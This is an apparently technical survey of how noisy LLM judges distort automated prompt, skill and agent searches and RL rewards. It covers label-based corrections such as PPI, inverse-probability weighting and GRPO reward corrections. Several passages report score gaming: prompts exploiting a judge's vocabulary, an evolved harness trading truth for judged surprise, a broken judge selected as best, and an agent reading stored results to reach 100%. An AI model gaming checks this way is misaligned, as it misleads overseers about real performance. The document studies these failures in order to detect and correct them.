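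A larger selection set made the scores more accurate but didn't always lead to better prompts. On TREC, the smaller Qwen model gained 24.2 points with 256 selection questions and 13.7 with 16. On GSM8K there was no clear difference. GEPA's true gains didn't grow with the validation set either, possibly because a fixed budget of model calls allows much less search when each candidate takes more calls to score. After 2,250 calls on TREC or Banking77, GEPA had about 91 candidates with 16 validation questions but only 9 with 256.

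None of the stricter rules Hu and Tang tried for accepting a change reliably beat keeping whatever scored better. They tried requiring a statistically significant improvement, confirming the winner on a second half of the questions, and adjusting for the expected share of harmful changes. The significance test lost 7.4 and 12.3 points of true gain in the two TREC settings because it rejected too many real improvements.

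All these tasks have answer keys and fixed scoring rules, so a judge didn't cause the inflated scores. A judge whose marks vary at random would add more noise, and one that favours certain candidates would add a bias that even 256 questions wouldn't reduce.

### Stored scores and fresh scores

The winner's curse also affects later comparisons if the search stores the incumbent's score. Suppose an incumbent is truly 40% accurate but won its place with a lucky 53%. A new candidate with a true accuracy of 45% will beat that score on 50 new questions only about 13% of the time. If the search also rescores the incumbent on 50 new questions, the better candidate will win about two-thirds of the time.

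Rescoring the incumbent requires extra evaluations and makes the search more likely to replace a good incumbent with a worse candidate. A candidate with an accuracy of 35% would beat the incumbent about 27% of the time on fresh scores, but less than 1% of the time against the stored 53%. Quality may therefore end up fluctuating around some average instead of continuing to rise.

Li (2026), in *Verifier Noise Is a Temperature*, asks what that average should be. Let π₀(*x*) be how often the search would hold candidate *x* if it accepted every proposed change, and let *f*(*x*) be the candidate's true quality. Under certain conditions, the share of time that a search with fresh scores spends on *x* is, in the long run, proportional to

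π₀(*x*) × e^(β*f*(*x*)).

The formula starts with the candidates that the language model tends to write anyway and favours the better ones. β measures how strongly it favours them. In physics, the same formula describes particles at a given temperature, and more noise acts like a higher temperature and weakens selection. The result is exact for one shape of noise if the changes are also reversible, a mathematical condition on how often the model moves between each pair of candidates. For other symmetric noise, it is an approximation that applies when each change is small.

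If the search scores both candidates on the same fresh sample of *m* questions, called a minibatch, then

β ≈ 1.6 × √*m*/τ,

where τ is the standard deviation of the difference between their scores on a single question. Doubling β therefore takes four times as many questions. Suppose, in another invented HotpotQA search, that τ is 0.5 and that the language model is equally likely to produce two candidates whose accuracies differ by 2 points. With 50 questions per comparison, the search would hold the better one about 1.6 times as often as the other. With 200 questions, the ratio would be about 2.5, and with 800 about 6.

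Li tested the formula on searches for programs that pack items into bins or plan a salesman's route. In each setting, Li first let a Claude model change programs without selection, used the results to predict the quality a search would reach, and recorded the prediction before running the search. Quality after 150 steps rose with the minibatch size in six of the seven settings, but any theory in which noise weakens selection would predict that. The predicted quality levels were wrong. On bin packing, searches achieved 62% to 88% of the predicted gain when the model edited the existing program, and 109% to 119% when it wrote a new one.

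The formula did even worse on prompts for counting letters in lists of words, scored by exact match. With minibatches of four questions, it predicted accuracies of 47% and 67% in the two settings, but the searches reached 76% and 78%. Li suggests that the runs without selection were too short to show what the model could write, but did not test this. On bin packing, searches that began from different programs of similar quality still differed in quality after 300 steps, so it is still unknown whether the formula describes where such searches end up. The formula is useful for understanding why larger minibatches help and why the benefit grows slowly, but not for predicting a score.

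Li also compared fresh and stored scores in one exploratory bin-packing setting. With one packing problem per score, the stored score ended 1.5 points too high. That error was three times the improvement in true quality from using 64 problems per score instead of one. The searches with stored scores also accepted fewer changes in the second half of each run, averaging between 0 and 1.5, compared with 5.5 to 13 for the searches with fresh scores.

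Even so, the programs they found were about as good. Fresh scores had a small advantage with 64 problems and none with one or four. In Li's simulations, searches with stored scores found better candidates at every budget. One likely reason for the difference is that fresh scoring tests both programs on the same problems, so a hard problem lowers both scores, while a stored score may come from an easier set. The main objection to a stored score is therefore that it estimates the incumbent's quality badly, though it does not always ruin the search.

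Li's experiments used no LLM judge, and their noise came from the choice of tasks. If a judge supplied the scores, *f* would be the judge's average mark instead of the true accuracy, and the tilt would favour whatever the judge accepts. Under the same assumptions as before, a search would hold candidate B about five times as often as the more accurate A with 50 questions per comparison, and about 30 times as often with 200. Fresh scores can't fix this, and they also achieve little if the judge rereads the same answers at temperature zero, since it will usually give the same marks.

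### When a search finds what the judge likes

In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), Wahi describes several months of running automatic prompt searches for contract analysis, legal compliance review and code quality checks. In one case, which *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* also discusses, a changed prompt raised the share of explanations that the judge passed from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision at identifying defects did not change. The new prompt used vocabulary that the judge favored.

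Such a mistake lasts longer in a prompt than in a single answer because the prompt shapes every later answer. People can read the prompt, but Wahi notes that they may still fail to predict the effect of added wording, since a one-line instruction can change a model's behaviour a great deal.

*Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects* (2026) describes another search, in which researchers evolved a harness for generating hypotheses about how machine-learning systems perform. The hypotheses could be checked against recorded results. The researchers evolved the harness to raise a judge's score, and the judge's prompt asked whether experts would find the hypotheses surprising. The score rose, but the share of hypotheses that were true fell by between 46% and 68%. The share also fell on a second benchmark and with a different model generating the hypotheses.

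The evolved harness banned the two types of claim that were most often true. Part of the loss came from asking the judge to reward surprising claims, which are less likely to be true in general, rather than from errors in its marks. The result comes from one harness and one run of the search, so it shows that this can happen but not how often.

Reference-free judges are probably easiest to mislead on questions they can't answer themselves. *Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) studies judges that decide which changes to keep in an agent's skills (reusable written instructions). It argues that a judge can evaluate answers only as well as it can solve the task, and that this limit is a better explanation than general biases for where such judges fail. On HotpotQA, a candidate could therefore score higher by giving the same wrong answers as the judge. For example, if the judge would wrongly answer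 that Andrew Wood's earlier band was Mother Love Bone, a prompt that makes the agent stop at the first band it finds will look like an improvement.

Researchers can detect this during a search by measuring correctness separately from the score that guides it. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) does this with small programming tasks. Claude Sonnet 5 writes eight solutions per round for twelve rounds, and the best two from each round seed the next. Half of each solution's score comes from the judge and half from visible software tests. Hidden tests, which don't affect the score, check whether the solution works. A solution counts as gaming the score if it scores at least 0.8 but fails the hidden tests. One that passes all the visible tests needs only 0.6 from the judge to reach 0.8. On HotpotQA, exact match on questions not used in the search could serve as the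 hidden tests.

### Choosing between answers to one question

Some searches use best-of-*N* selection, which chooses between several answers to the same question instead of between whole agents. A judge can be bad at this even if its scores agree well with the oracle overall. In an invented set of 100 HotpotQA questions with four answers each, all four answers are correct on 50 easy questions, and only one is correct on each of 50 hard ones. A judge gives 0.9 to every answer to an easy question and 0.2 to every answer to a hard one. Its scores have a correlation of 0.77 with correctness, but all four answers to a question get the same score, so its choices would be correct 62.5% of the time, the same as random choices. A perfect judge would reach 100%.

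*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) found a milder version of this with 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. Each prompt had four responses from Llama models, and each response had a reference score and a score from 0 to 100 by GPT-5. The correlation between the two scores was 0.47 over all responses, but only 0.27 once Landesberg removed the differences between prompts. Choosing the response with the highest GPT-5 score achieved 21.0% of the improvement over random choice that a perfect judge would have. This method picked the best response 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for random choice.

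Ties were a large part of the problem. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and gave both responses the same score in 67% of comparisons. When Landesberg showed it two responses together and asked which was better, ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9% on a set of 7,000 pairs, and the recovered share of the possible gain rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. Some of those pairs were very easy, which raised both figures. In a stricter test with four responses and a limited budget, however, comparing every pair did worse than scoring each response separately.

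Five judges that scored the same 500 prompts differed widely:

| Judge | Correlation over all responses | Correlation within prompts | Share of possible gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

For every judge, the overall correlation was higher than the correlation within prompts. The two measures can also rank judges differently. Claude Sonnet 4 had a higher overall correlation than GPT-4.1-mini but a lower one within prompts. Ordinary calibration, which can't reorder the responses, raised the overall correlation by about 23% on average but left the recovered gain almost unchanged.

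The 21% comes from open-ended chat prompts with imperfect reference scores, so it doesn't predict the result on HotpotQA. The distinction between the two correlations still applies there. An audit with one answer per question can measure a judge's error rates, but it can't show whether the judge picks the right answer from several. To test that, the testers need several answers to each question, and the most informative questions are those that drew both correct and wrong answers.

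A search over whole agents instead needs the judge's average marks to rank the agents correctly. High overall agreement is poor evidence of that too, as Arawjo's example of interview feedback showed.

An audit's results also depend on which candidates it includes. When Landesberg added deliberately bad responses, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and the recovered gain from 21.0% to 67.2%, although the judge was no better at telling similar responses apart. A search often begins with very different candidates and later compares small variations on one good candidate, so an audit of the early candidates may make the judge look more useful than it will be later.

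### Skills that never seem to fail

An agent that writes its own skills also has to discard the bad ones. *Library Drift* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues) cites an evaluation in which skills written by language models brought no improvement on average, while skills selected by people added 16.2 points. The paper argues that a growing collection of skills can hold an agent back if nothing removes those that don't work, partly because the agent retrieves the wrong ones.

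In *The Blind Curator* (2026), the same team studies what happens when a judge decides whether a skill has failed. They added errors to a scoring rule that is always correct, so any change in the agent's behaviour had to come from those errors. They tested this mainly on report writing, with a check on code generation. The agent still discarded bad skills when errors were equally likely in both directions, but it stopped discarding them when failures were scored as successes too often, and collecting more data did not help.

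A hypothetical rule shows how a sharp limit can arise. Suppose an agent discards any skill whose answers the judge accepts less than half the time. One skill leads to correct answers only 30% of the time, and the judge rejects 5% of correct answers.

| Judge's errors | Acceptance rate for the bad skill | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of wrong answers accepted | 42.5% | discarded |
| 35% of wrong answers accepted | 53.0% | kept |
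| 20% of all marks reversed at random | 38.0% | discarded |

The agent keeps the skill once the judge accepts more than about 31% of its wrong answers. Above that limit, adding questions makes the agent more likely to keep it. By contrast, randomly reversing fewer than half of the marks can move the acceptance rate towards 50% but never past it, so with enough questions the agent will still discard the skill.

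Zhang and colleagues found that the agent failed to discard bad skills in every domain they tested, except with graders that almost never marked a failure as a pass. The agent's overall performance fell only when the same grading errors also stopped it from creating new skills, and otherwise held steady. Developers who watch only the average score could therefore miss that the agent has stopped removing bad skills. They can test the judge directly before deployment by inserting known defects and counting how many it passes.

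## Using audited labels to correct the search

Developers can use labels to correct a judge-guided search before it starts, while it runs or after it ends. The table compares five approaches for an invented search that tries 40 versions of an agent on 500 questions each. Exact-match labels are free on HotpotQA because it has an answer key, but labeling costs matter when each label needs a human reviewer.

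| Approach | Labels needed | What it can correct |
|---|---|---|
| Let fixed checks overrule the judge | none during the search, some to test the checks | errors that a program can recognise |
| Label three finalists on 200 new questions each | 600 | the choice between finalists and their reported scores |
| Refit the judge before the search | about 800 | errors that also occur in the labelled runs |
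| Label a tenth of all answers during the search | 2,000 | large differences in how the judge treats the candidates |
| Measure the judge gap with 200 labels per candidate | 8,000 | the same differences, more precisely |

### Why judge scores alone are not enough

In the invented comparison from the previous section, the judge accepts 51.5% of candidate A's answers and 59% of B's, although A is 2 points more accurate. Having the judge mark more answers doesn't help, because a B that really is better could get the same score:

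| | A | B, if it is worse | B, if it is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 42% | 40% | 52% |
| False-accept rate | 20% | 35% | 20% |
| False-reject rate | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Judge's acceptance rate | 51.5% | 59% | 59% |

A developer who sees only the judge's scores can't tell whether B is better or worse, so any selection rule based on those scores must choose B equally often in both situations. If the rule chooses B 70% of the time, it is wrong 70% of the time when B is worse and 30% of the time when B is better. No percentage makes the rule right more than half the time in both situations.

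*Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (Ao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves this in general. If there is no limit on how much the judge's bias can vary between candidates and questions, then for any procedure that uses only judge scores, there are two situations that produce the same data but have different best candidates. In at least one of them, the procedure picks the wrong candidate at least half the time. In one of the paper's simulations, where the bias differed between candidates, selection by judge score never found the best one.

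The theorem describes the worst case, and outside knowledge can improve on it. If developers knew that B's judge gap was at most 5 points larger than A's, a reliable 7.5-point lead would prove that B was better. But such a limit is hard to justify without labels. In the SWE-bench study described earlier, judges' false-accept rates ranged from 2% to 95% across agents.

### Labelling the finalists

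A search can save its best few candidates and have reviewers label their answers to questions the search never used. The new questions remove the winner's curse in the search's own scores, but choosing the finalist with the highest labelled score introduces a smaller upward bias of the same kind. If three finalists are all 40% accurate and each answers its own 200 questions, the highest labelled score will be about 3 points too high on average. An unbiased score for the winner requires another set of labels.

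A more serious problem is that the finalists may all be poor. If the search discarded A because B scored higher, and then tried only variations of B, labelling those variations can't recover A. Developers can reduce this risk by saving candidates from different stages of the search, including some that the judge ranked lower.

### Measuring the judge gap for each candidate

To correct scores during the search, developers can label some of each candidate's answers and subtract that candidate's own judge gap, as in PPI. With 200 labels each for A and B, the invented case would on average look like this:

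| | A | B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's acceptance rate | 51.5% | 59.0% | −7.5 points |
| Judge gap | 9.5 points | 19.0 points | −9.5 points |
| Corrected accuracy | 42.0% | 40.0% | +2.0 points |
| Standard error | 2.5 points | 3.1 points | 4.0 points |

The standard errors assume that the judge has marked so many answers that only the number of audited labels limits precision. The correction removes B's false lead only because it uses a separate gap for each candidate.

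However, there are too few labels to show that A is better. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −6 to +10 points, and A would come out ahead in only about 69% of such audits. Tuning the PPI weight would reduce the standard error only to about 3.6 points, and using the 400 labels without the judge would give a standard error of 4.9 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point difference at the 5% significance level, developers would need about 6,300 labels for each candidate.

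Few searches need that much precision, because choosing B by mistake lowers accuracy by only 2 points. The correction is more useful for avoiding larger mistakes. If B were 10 points less accurate than A and the judge's error rates stayed the same, the corrected scores would rank A above B about 99% of the time with 200 audited labels for each.

### Labelling the same questions for both candidates

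Two versions of an agent often give the same answer to a question. If the judge grades that answer incorrectly, it should make the same mistake for both versions, and the mistake cancels when developers compare them. For example, if both versions say that Andrew Wood's earlier band was Mother Love Bone and the judge wrongly accepts it both times, neither version gains an advantage.

Labelling the same questions for both candidates takes advantage of this. Let *s*ᴬ and *s*ᴮ be the standard deviations of the judge's error on a single answer, 0.36 and 0.44 in the invented case, and let *r* be the correlation between the two errors on the same question. With *n* shared questions, the variance of the corrected difference is

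(*s*ᴬ² + *s*ᴮ² − 2*r* × *s*ᴬ × *s*ᴮ)/*n*.

Shared questions can also save labelling time. Much of a reviewer's time on a HotpotQA question goes to finding the correct answer and its acceptable forms, which the reviewer can then use to mark both candidates' answers. The next table assumes that *r* is 0.5.

| Questions labelled | Questions a reviewer must research | Standard error of the difference | Chance that A comes out ahead |
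|---|---|---|---|
| 200 for A and another 200 for B | 400 | 4.0 points | 69% |
| The same 200 for both | 200 | 2.9 points | 76% |
| The same 400 for both | 400 | 2.0 points | 84% |

For the same amount of research, using shared questions halves the standard error. Detecting the 2-point difference with 80% probability would still require about 3,200 shared questions.

Ao and colleagues prove in the November 2026 version of their paper that sharing a label between candidates can lower the cost of finding the best one, even if the judge's scores carry no information. The label must be a fact about the question, such as the correct answer or the right category for a customer's request. A reviewer's opinion of one explanation doesn't apply to another, and a preference for A's answer over B's can't be used to assess a third candidate's answer.

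### Labelling selected answers during the search

Developers may want to spend labels on the answers that look most suspicious, but a simple average of those labels is misleading. Suppose B answers 1,000 questions. The reviewers suspect that the judge is too lenient, so they label each accepted answer with a 50% chance and each rejected one with a 10% chance. On average, they get these invented counts:

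| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All answers | 590 | 410 | 1,000 |
| Labelled answers | 295 | 41 | 336 |
| Labelled answers that are correct | 190 | 2 | 192 |
| Weight of each label | 2 | 10 | |
| Correct answers after weighting | 380 | 20 | 400 |

The unweighted average of the labels is 192/336, or 57%, while B's true accuracy is 40%. The average is too high because most of the labels come from answers that the judge accepted. More labels would not correct this, because the average would converge to 57%. Ao and colleagues prove that such an average can stay wrong however many labels it includes.

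Inverse-probability weighting solves the problem by giving each label a weight of one divided by its chance of selection. An accepted answer had a 1 in 2 chance, so its label counts twice, once for itself and once for an accepted answer that nobody labelled. A rejected answer had a 1 in 10 chance, so its label counts ten times. The weighted total is 400 correct answers out of 1,000, which is the true 40%.

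The same weights correct the judge gap. The reviewers found 105 false accepts, representing 210, and 2 false rejects, representing 20. The gap is (210 − 20)/1,000, or 19 points, and subtracting it from the judge's 59% gives 40% again. Ao and colleagues use this second calculation, which uses the judge's marks on every answer.

The weights work only if every answer had a known, nonzero chance of being selected. If a reviewer picks out answers that look odd, those chances are unknown, so the labels are useful for finding bugs but not for estimating accuracy. Very small chances are also a problem because they let a few labels change the estimate a lot. If the reviewers labelled only 1% of rejected answers, each of those labels would have a weight of 100, and one more correct answer among them would raise B's estimated accuracy by 10 points.

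Ao and colleagues therefore recommend setting a minimum labelling rate for every kind of case and recording each answer's chance of being selected for labelling when the decision is made. Above that minimum, the most efficient labelling rate for each kind of answer is proportional to the square root of the judge's average squared error on it. In the invented case, the judge is wrong about 36% of the answers it accepts from B and 5% of those it rejects. The most efficient rate for accepted answers is therefore about 2.7 times the rate for rejected ones, which would take about 15% fewer labels than a uniform rate for the same precision.

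In simulations by Ao and colleagues with four candidates, where a label cost 20 times as much as a judge's mark, targeted labelling cut the total cost by 48% to 50% compared with labelling at a uniform rate. The savings were smaller in another simulation, where the variance of the judge's errors was five times as high in half the cases as in the rest. Targeting saved 21% if these variances were known in advance, and 8% if they had to be estimated from the labels, as they would have to be in a search on a new task.

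Their full method, PP-LUCB, repeatedly evaluates the leading candidate and its strongest rival, labels some of the results, and updates a corrected interval for each. It stops when the leader's interval is entirely above all the others. Results on real tasks depended on how far apart the candidates were:

| Task | Candidates | Lead of the best | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting support tickets by priority | 3 | 17 points | best candidate chosen in 40 of 40 trials |
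| Designing a ticket queue | 6 | 1.5 points over the next-best design | best design chosen in 75% to 85% of trials |
| Comparing chat models (MT-Bench) | 6 | small | best model chosen in 32% of trials |

On the ticket queue, the success rate rose from 75% to 85% as the share of labelled cases rose from about 6% to 50%. Two of the six candidates had the best design, so a random choice would have succeeded a third of the time.

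The support-ticket result is only limited evidence for the method. All three candidates sorted tickets about equally well, and the winner led because the score penalised long outputs. A program could have measured length without any labels. The trials were also too short for the stopping rule to confirm a winner. By the paper's formula, 100 evaluations of one candidate leave the judge's average uncertain by about 21 points in either direction, before counting the uncertainty in the judge gap. With a limit of 200 evaluations in total, the intervals would have been too wide to confirm a 17-point lead. The correct choices are evidence that the corrected averages ranked these candidates well, but they don't show that the method can guarantee a winner with so little data.

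### Refitting the judge on labelled runs

Labels can also improve the judge before the search begins. *JET* (Teng, Cai and An, 2026) did this for agents on WebShop, a simulated online shop that gives a reward from 0 to 1 based on how well a purchase meets the customer's request. The judge is a program that extracts evidence from a record of the agent's actions, asks a language model for an assessment, and adjusts the resulting score. A coding model rewrote this program over 20 rounds to bring its scores closer to the true rewards on 500 clothing tasks. *JET* used another 300 labelled tasks to choose which version to keep.

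On 300 further clothing tasks, the judge's mean absolute error fell from 0.148 to 0.117. In one example, an agent bought a rug of the right colour and price but the wrong size, which earned a true reward of 0.83. A judge with a fixed, hand-written rubric gave it 0.32, partly because of a price problem that didn't exist, while the evolved judge gave it 0.83.

Teng and colleagues also tested whether calibrating the fixed-rubric judge's scores would give the same improvement. They fitted a function that changes the scores without reversing their order. The table compares mean absolute errors on clothing tasks and on other products, using records from two sets of searches.

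| Judge | Clothing | Other products, search guided by fixed rubric | Other products, search guided by evolved judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rubric | 0.158 | 0.225 | 0.224 |
| Fixed rubric, calibrated | 0.149 | 0.223 | 0.225 |
| Evolved | 0.117 | 0.168 | 0.184 |
| Evolved, without its language model | 0.115 | 0.153 | 0.170 |

Calibration helped a little on clothing and hardly at all on other products, and it didn't change the average reward of the selected agents. A rewritten program can check details such as size, which adjusting a score can't do.

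Teng and colleagues then froze the evolved judge and used it to guide 40 rounds of changes to the shopping agent on products other than clothing, without access to the true rewards. They ran five searches with each judge and tested the selected agents on 500 new tasks. When the searches started from a basic agent, the average reward was 0.79 with the evolved judge and 0.70 with the fixed rubric, and the share of perfect purchases was 51% compared with 37%. When they started from an agent already trained on clothing, the average reward was 0.70 with the evolved judge and 0.67 with the fixed rubric. With only five searches each, that difference could easily be due to chance.

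Even the larger gain is uncertain. In a separate series of five searches with the same tasks, starting agent and number of rounds, an evolved judge reached only 0.69 on new tasks, no better than the fixed rubric did in the main experiment. This series didn't include the fixed rubric, so it's unclear whether the evolved judge still had an advantage. The evolved judge did beat a judge for which only the prompt was optimised, which reached 0.58.

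The evolved judge was worse than the fixed rubric at recognising complete failures. In two sets of 500 runs, 15 and 22 purchases had a true reward of zero. The evolved judge gave them average scores of 0.40 and 0.30, while the fixed rubric gave 0.15 in both sets. These failures were too rare to affect the average error much. On HotpotQA, an answer scored by exact match is either right or a complete failure, so a judge with this weakness could have a high false-accept rate. A search might also move towards such failures if they became an easy way to get a score of 0.40.

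JET provides some evidence that labelling only the finalists of a search achieves little. If Teng and colleagues had picked the truly best agent from each search guided by the fixed rubric, the average reward on the search tasks would have risen from 0.697 to 0.705. The searches guided by the evolved judge reached 0.780, so perfect final selection would have closed only about 10% of the difference. Most of the difference came from the candidates that each search produced, which labelling finalists can't change.

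It is unclear how well this approach would work for a reference-free HotpotQA judge. WebShop uses the same scoring rule for clothing and other products, and a program can infer much of that rule by comparing a request with a purchase. This probably explains why the evolved judge was just as accurate without its language model. For HotpotQA, a rule about the form of an answer can't establish that Wood's earlier band was Malfunkshun. Rewriting the judge could still add useful checks, such as whether a retrieved passage links the answer to the person in the question.

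Refitting also needs enough labels to avoid overfitting. Wahi tuned a judge's prompt on 15 code directories until the judge matched the reference score exactly on 80% of them, but it matched on only 51.9% of the full set of 54. Four rounds of rewording the rubric did not improve agreement on the full set. Asking the judge for its reasoning before the score raised agreement from 42.6% to 51.9%, but that is only five more directories, and a model had produced the reference scores for 39 of the 54.

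### Letting fixed checks overrule the judge

A program can catch some errors without a judge, such as an empty answer, a list of ten bands where the question asks for one, or a reply to a yes/no question that contains neither "yes" nor "no". If these checks can overrule the judge, persuasive wording won't get such an answer accepted.

Wahi used this arrangement in the prompt searches described earlier. One model proposed changes to a prompt and another graded them, but the search rejected any change that failed a fixed check, whatever its grade. The checks limited the number of edits, looked for instructions to read files, and confirmed that the output format still worked. Wahi added the format check after a prompt change altered the output format and crashed the scoring program, even though the answers were correct. In another early failure, a search replaced a judge's entire rubric with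 a placeholder. The broken judge returned no usable scores, so the evaluation program gave every item a default score of 3 out of 5. The default scores happened to be closer to the reference scores than the original judge's were, so the search selected the broken prompt as the best.

In about 50 rounds of search, the system blocked or reversed 13 changes. Six of them had passed the text checks and the grader had approved them, but they lowered the pass rate when the system ran the changed prompt on labelled cases, once from 88.9% to 33.3%. Reading the changes had not revealed the problem. Two other rejections happened partly because the system's instructions allowed more examples per change than its check did.

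Wahi also planted test cases with reference answers that no honest analysis could produce, so a perfect score shows that the agent has found the answer key. In one early test, an agent read stored results and scored 100%. It scored 68.1% without access to those files. For the same purpose, a HotpotQA search could include a few questions with deliberately false reference answers.

These results come from one practitioner's account of private systems. Most of the test sets had fewer than 20 cases, the pass rates came from single runs, and all the models belonged to one family. The best evidence that the improvements generalise comes from a search that gained 11.1 points on its own cases and 10.5 on held-out ones, but the held-out gain was only two of 19 cases.

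Writing good checks for each task takes time. *VeriEvolve* (Li, Yuksel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model can write them. For each of 30 file-management tasks, a model invented correct and incorrect results and wrote a program to tell them apart. The program then guided a search for better agent instructions. The number of tasks completed rose from 6 to 18 for GLM-5.2, a weaker model, and from 27 to 30 for a Claude model. The study did not compare the search with simply making the same number of attempts, so repeated tries may explain part of the gain.

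The programs agreed with the benchmark's own human-written checks on all 141 invented results, but on only 113 of 122 different results that agents later produced. The programs accepted 3 of the 75 wrong results and rejected 6 of the 47 correct ones. One program checked for placeholder files in only five of the eight folders that needed them, so it accepted a result with three missing.

Li and colleagues never showed the benchmark's checks to the models, but they used the checks to decide which programs were accurate enough to guide a search, to find the three false accepts, and to confirm the correct results that served as examples for repairs. The repairs corrected all three programs. Li and colleagues also considered replacing the benchmark's checks by flagging any accepted result that differed from the stronger model's. This would have caught all three false accepts, but also flagged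 10 of the 18 correct results. Fixed programs can therefore reduce the number of labels a search needs, but developers still need some independent labels to find out where the programs are wrong.

Fixed checks would help less with a reference-free HotpotQA judge. In the earlier invented breakdown of wrong answers, the judge already rejected every answer of the wrong type, such as a year when the question asked for a band. A check on answer type would have caught no more errors, and the wrong answer "Mother Love Bone" would pass it because it is a band.

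Making a check's result final also makes its mistakes more damaging. In one of Wahi's searches, a data-processing error had marked a contract as compliant although it lacked required tax clauses. The agent correctly reported the missing clauses, the evaluation counted this as an error, and the search deleted the tax rules from the prompt. If exact match could overrule the judge in a HotpotQA search, the search could similarly focus on shortening answers that were already right.

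## Correcting judge rewards in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning uses every mark from the judge to change the agent itself, whereas an evolutionary search uses the marks to choose between finished candidates. In GRPO, an answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The agent learns nothing from the judge's marks on a question if it accepts all of the group's answers or rejects all of them.

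### How random errors shrink the reward

Let *f* be the judge's false-accept rate and *r* its false-reject rate. A wrong answer, with a true reward of 0, earns *f* on average, and a correct one, with a true reward of 1, earns 1 − *r*. The earlier formula for the judge's acceptance rate therefore also holds for a single answer:

expected judge reward = *f* + (1 − *f* − *r*) × true reward = *f* + *J* × true reward.

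With the invented judge's error rates of 20% and 5%, a wrong answer gets 0.20 on average and a correct one 0.95. Subtracting the group's mean removes the 0.20 that every answer receives, leaving a difference of 0.75 between correct and wrong answers, where a perfect judge would give 1. Class-conditional error therefore multiplies the training signal by *J*. Gupta and Joshi (2026) note in *Checking the Checkers*, a synthesis of 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards, that this is exact when GRPO only subtracts the mean, and that dividing by the standard deviation adds a further factor.

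The hypothetical judge would still push the agent in the right direction on average, but its errors add noise, so training needs more answers to find that direction. If the agent is right 40% of the time, the squared correlation between the judge's marks and the truth is 0.54, so training needs roughly 1/0.54, or 1.9, times as many answers for the same precision.

An agent learns nothing from a judge with a *J* of zero and learns to give wrong answers if *J* is negative. Gupta and Joshi report that they found this pattern in code generation experiments, although false accepts were more harmful than the formula predicts. At a *J* of 0.3, the final score was 16.0 when most errors were false rejects and 14.6 when most were false accepts, compared with 20.8 without errors. Random errors can also lower the final accuracy when training has a fixed budget or penalizes moving away from the original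 model, since the errors shrink the reward relative to the penalty.

### The backward correction

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, derive two ways to use the error rates in training. The backward correction solves the formula above for the true reward:

corrected reward = (judge's mark − *f*) / *J*.

With the invented rates, an accepted answer gets (1 − 0.20)/0.75 = 1.067 and a rejected one gets (0 − 0.20)/0.75 = −0.267. The averages are then correct:

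- A correct answer gets 0.95 × 1.067 + 0.05 × (−0.267) = 1.
- A wrong answer gets 0.20 × 1.067 + 0.80 × (−0.267) = 0.

This applies the Rogan–Gladen correction to each mark separately, so it also needs both error rates, amplifies noise when *J* is small and doesn't identify which marks are wrong. If the judge wrongly accepts Mother Love Bone as Andrew Wood's earlier band, the correction raises that answer's reward from 1 to 1.067.

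### Why group normalisation cancels it

The backward correction has no effect if a developer applies it to the rewards and then runs ordinary GRPO. Suppose the judge accepts one of four answers:

| | Accepted answer | Each rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's mark | 1 | 0 |
| Advantage from the judge's marks | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| Corrected reward | 1.067 | −0.267 |
| Advantage from the corrected rewards | +1.73 | −0.58 |

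The correction subtracts one constant from every mark and divides by another. GRPO then subtracts the group's mean, which removes the first constant, and divides by the group's standard deviation, which removes the second. Cai and colleagues therefore subtract the mean corrected reward of the other answers in the group and replace the standard deviation with a scale that is fixed or changes slowly during training. In the example, the accepted answer's advantage becomes 1.33 and each rejected answer's becomes −0.44.

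Without any correction, the same calculation would give 1 and −0.33. The false-accept rate cancels again, so the audit's only effect is to multiply the update by 1/*J*. This factor matters when the reward is balanced against a penalty for changing the model, but otherwise a higher learning rate would have much the same effect.

A correction can change the direction of training only if the audit gives different error rates for different answers to the same question. Suppose the judge accepts 40% of long wrong answers but only 10% of short wrong ones. Uncorrected training would favour the long wrong answers, because their average reward is 0.40 rather than 0.10. Correcting each kind with its own rates brings both averages to zero. This works only while the rates stay as they were in the audit, which is doubtful once the agent starts to change.

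### The forward correction

The second method, the forward correction, needs only the false-reject rate, *r*. It replaces the advantage with a weight of *r* for an accepted answer and *r* − 1 for a rejected one. The next table uses the invented rates to compare it with the backward correction.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Average for a correct answer | Average for a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
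| Judge's mark | 1 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| Backward correction | 1.067 | −0.267 | 1 | 0 |
| Forward correction | 0.05 | −0.95 | 0 | −0.75 |

On average, the forward correction lowers the probability of wrong answers and does not directly change that of correct ones. Because the probabilities add up to 1, correct answers still become more likely. The difference between the two averages is *J* again, so the update is smaller but in the right direction. The method never divides by *J*, so it avoids the backward correction's problem with weak judges.

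Cai and colleagues don't subtract the group's mean from these weights, because that would turn them back into an ordinary update. Groups with identical marks therefore affect training. If the judge rejects all four answers, each gets a weight of −0.95, whereas ordinary GRPO would ignore the question.

Cai and colleagues use a rule-based checker for the reward. To estimate its false-reject rate during training, they send a random fraction of its rejections to a small language model and scale up the number overturned by inverse-probability weighting. They assume that everything the checker accepted is correct.

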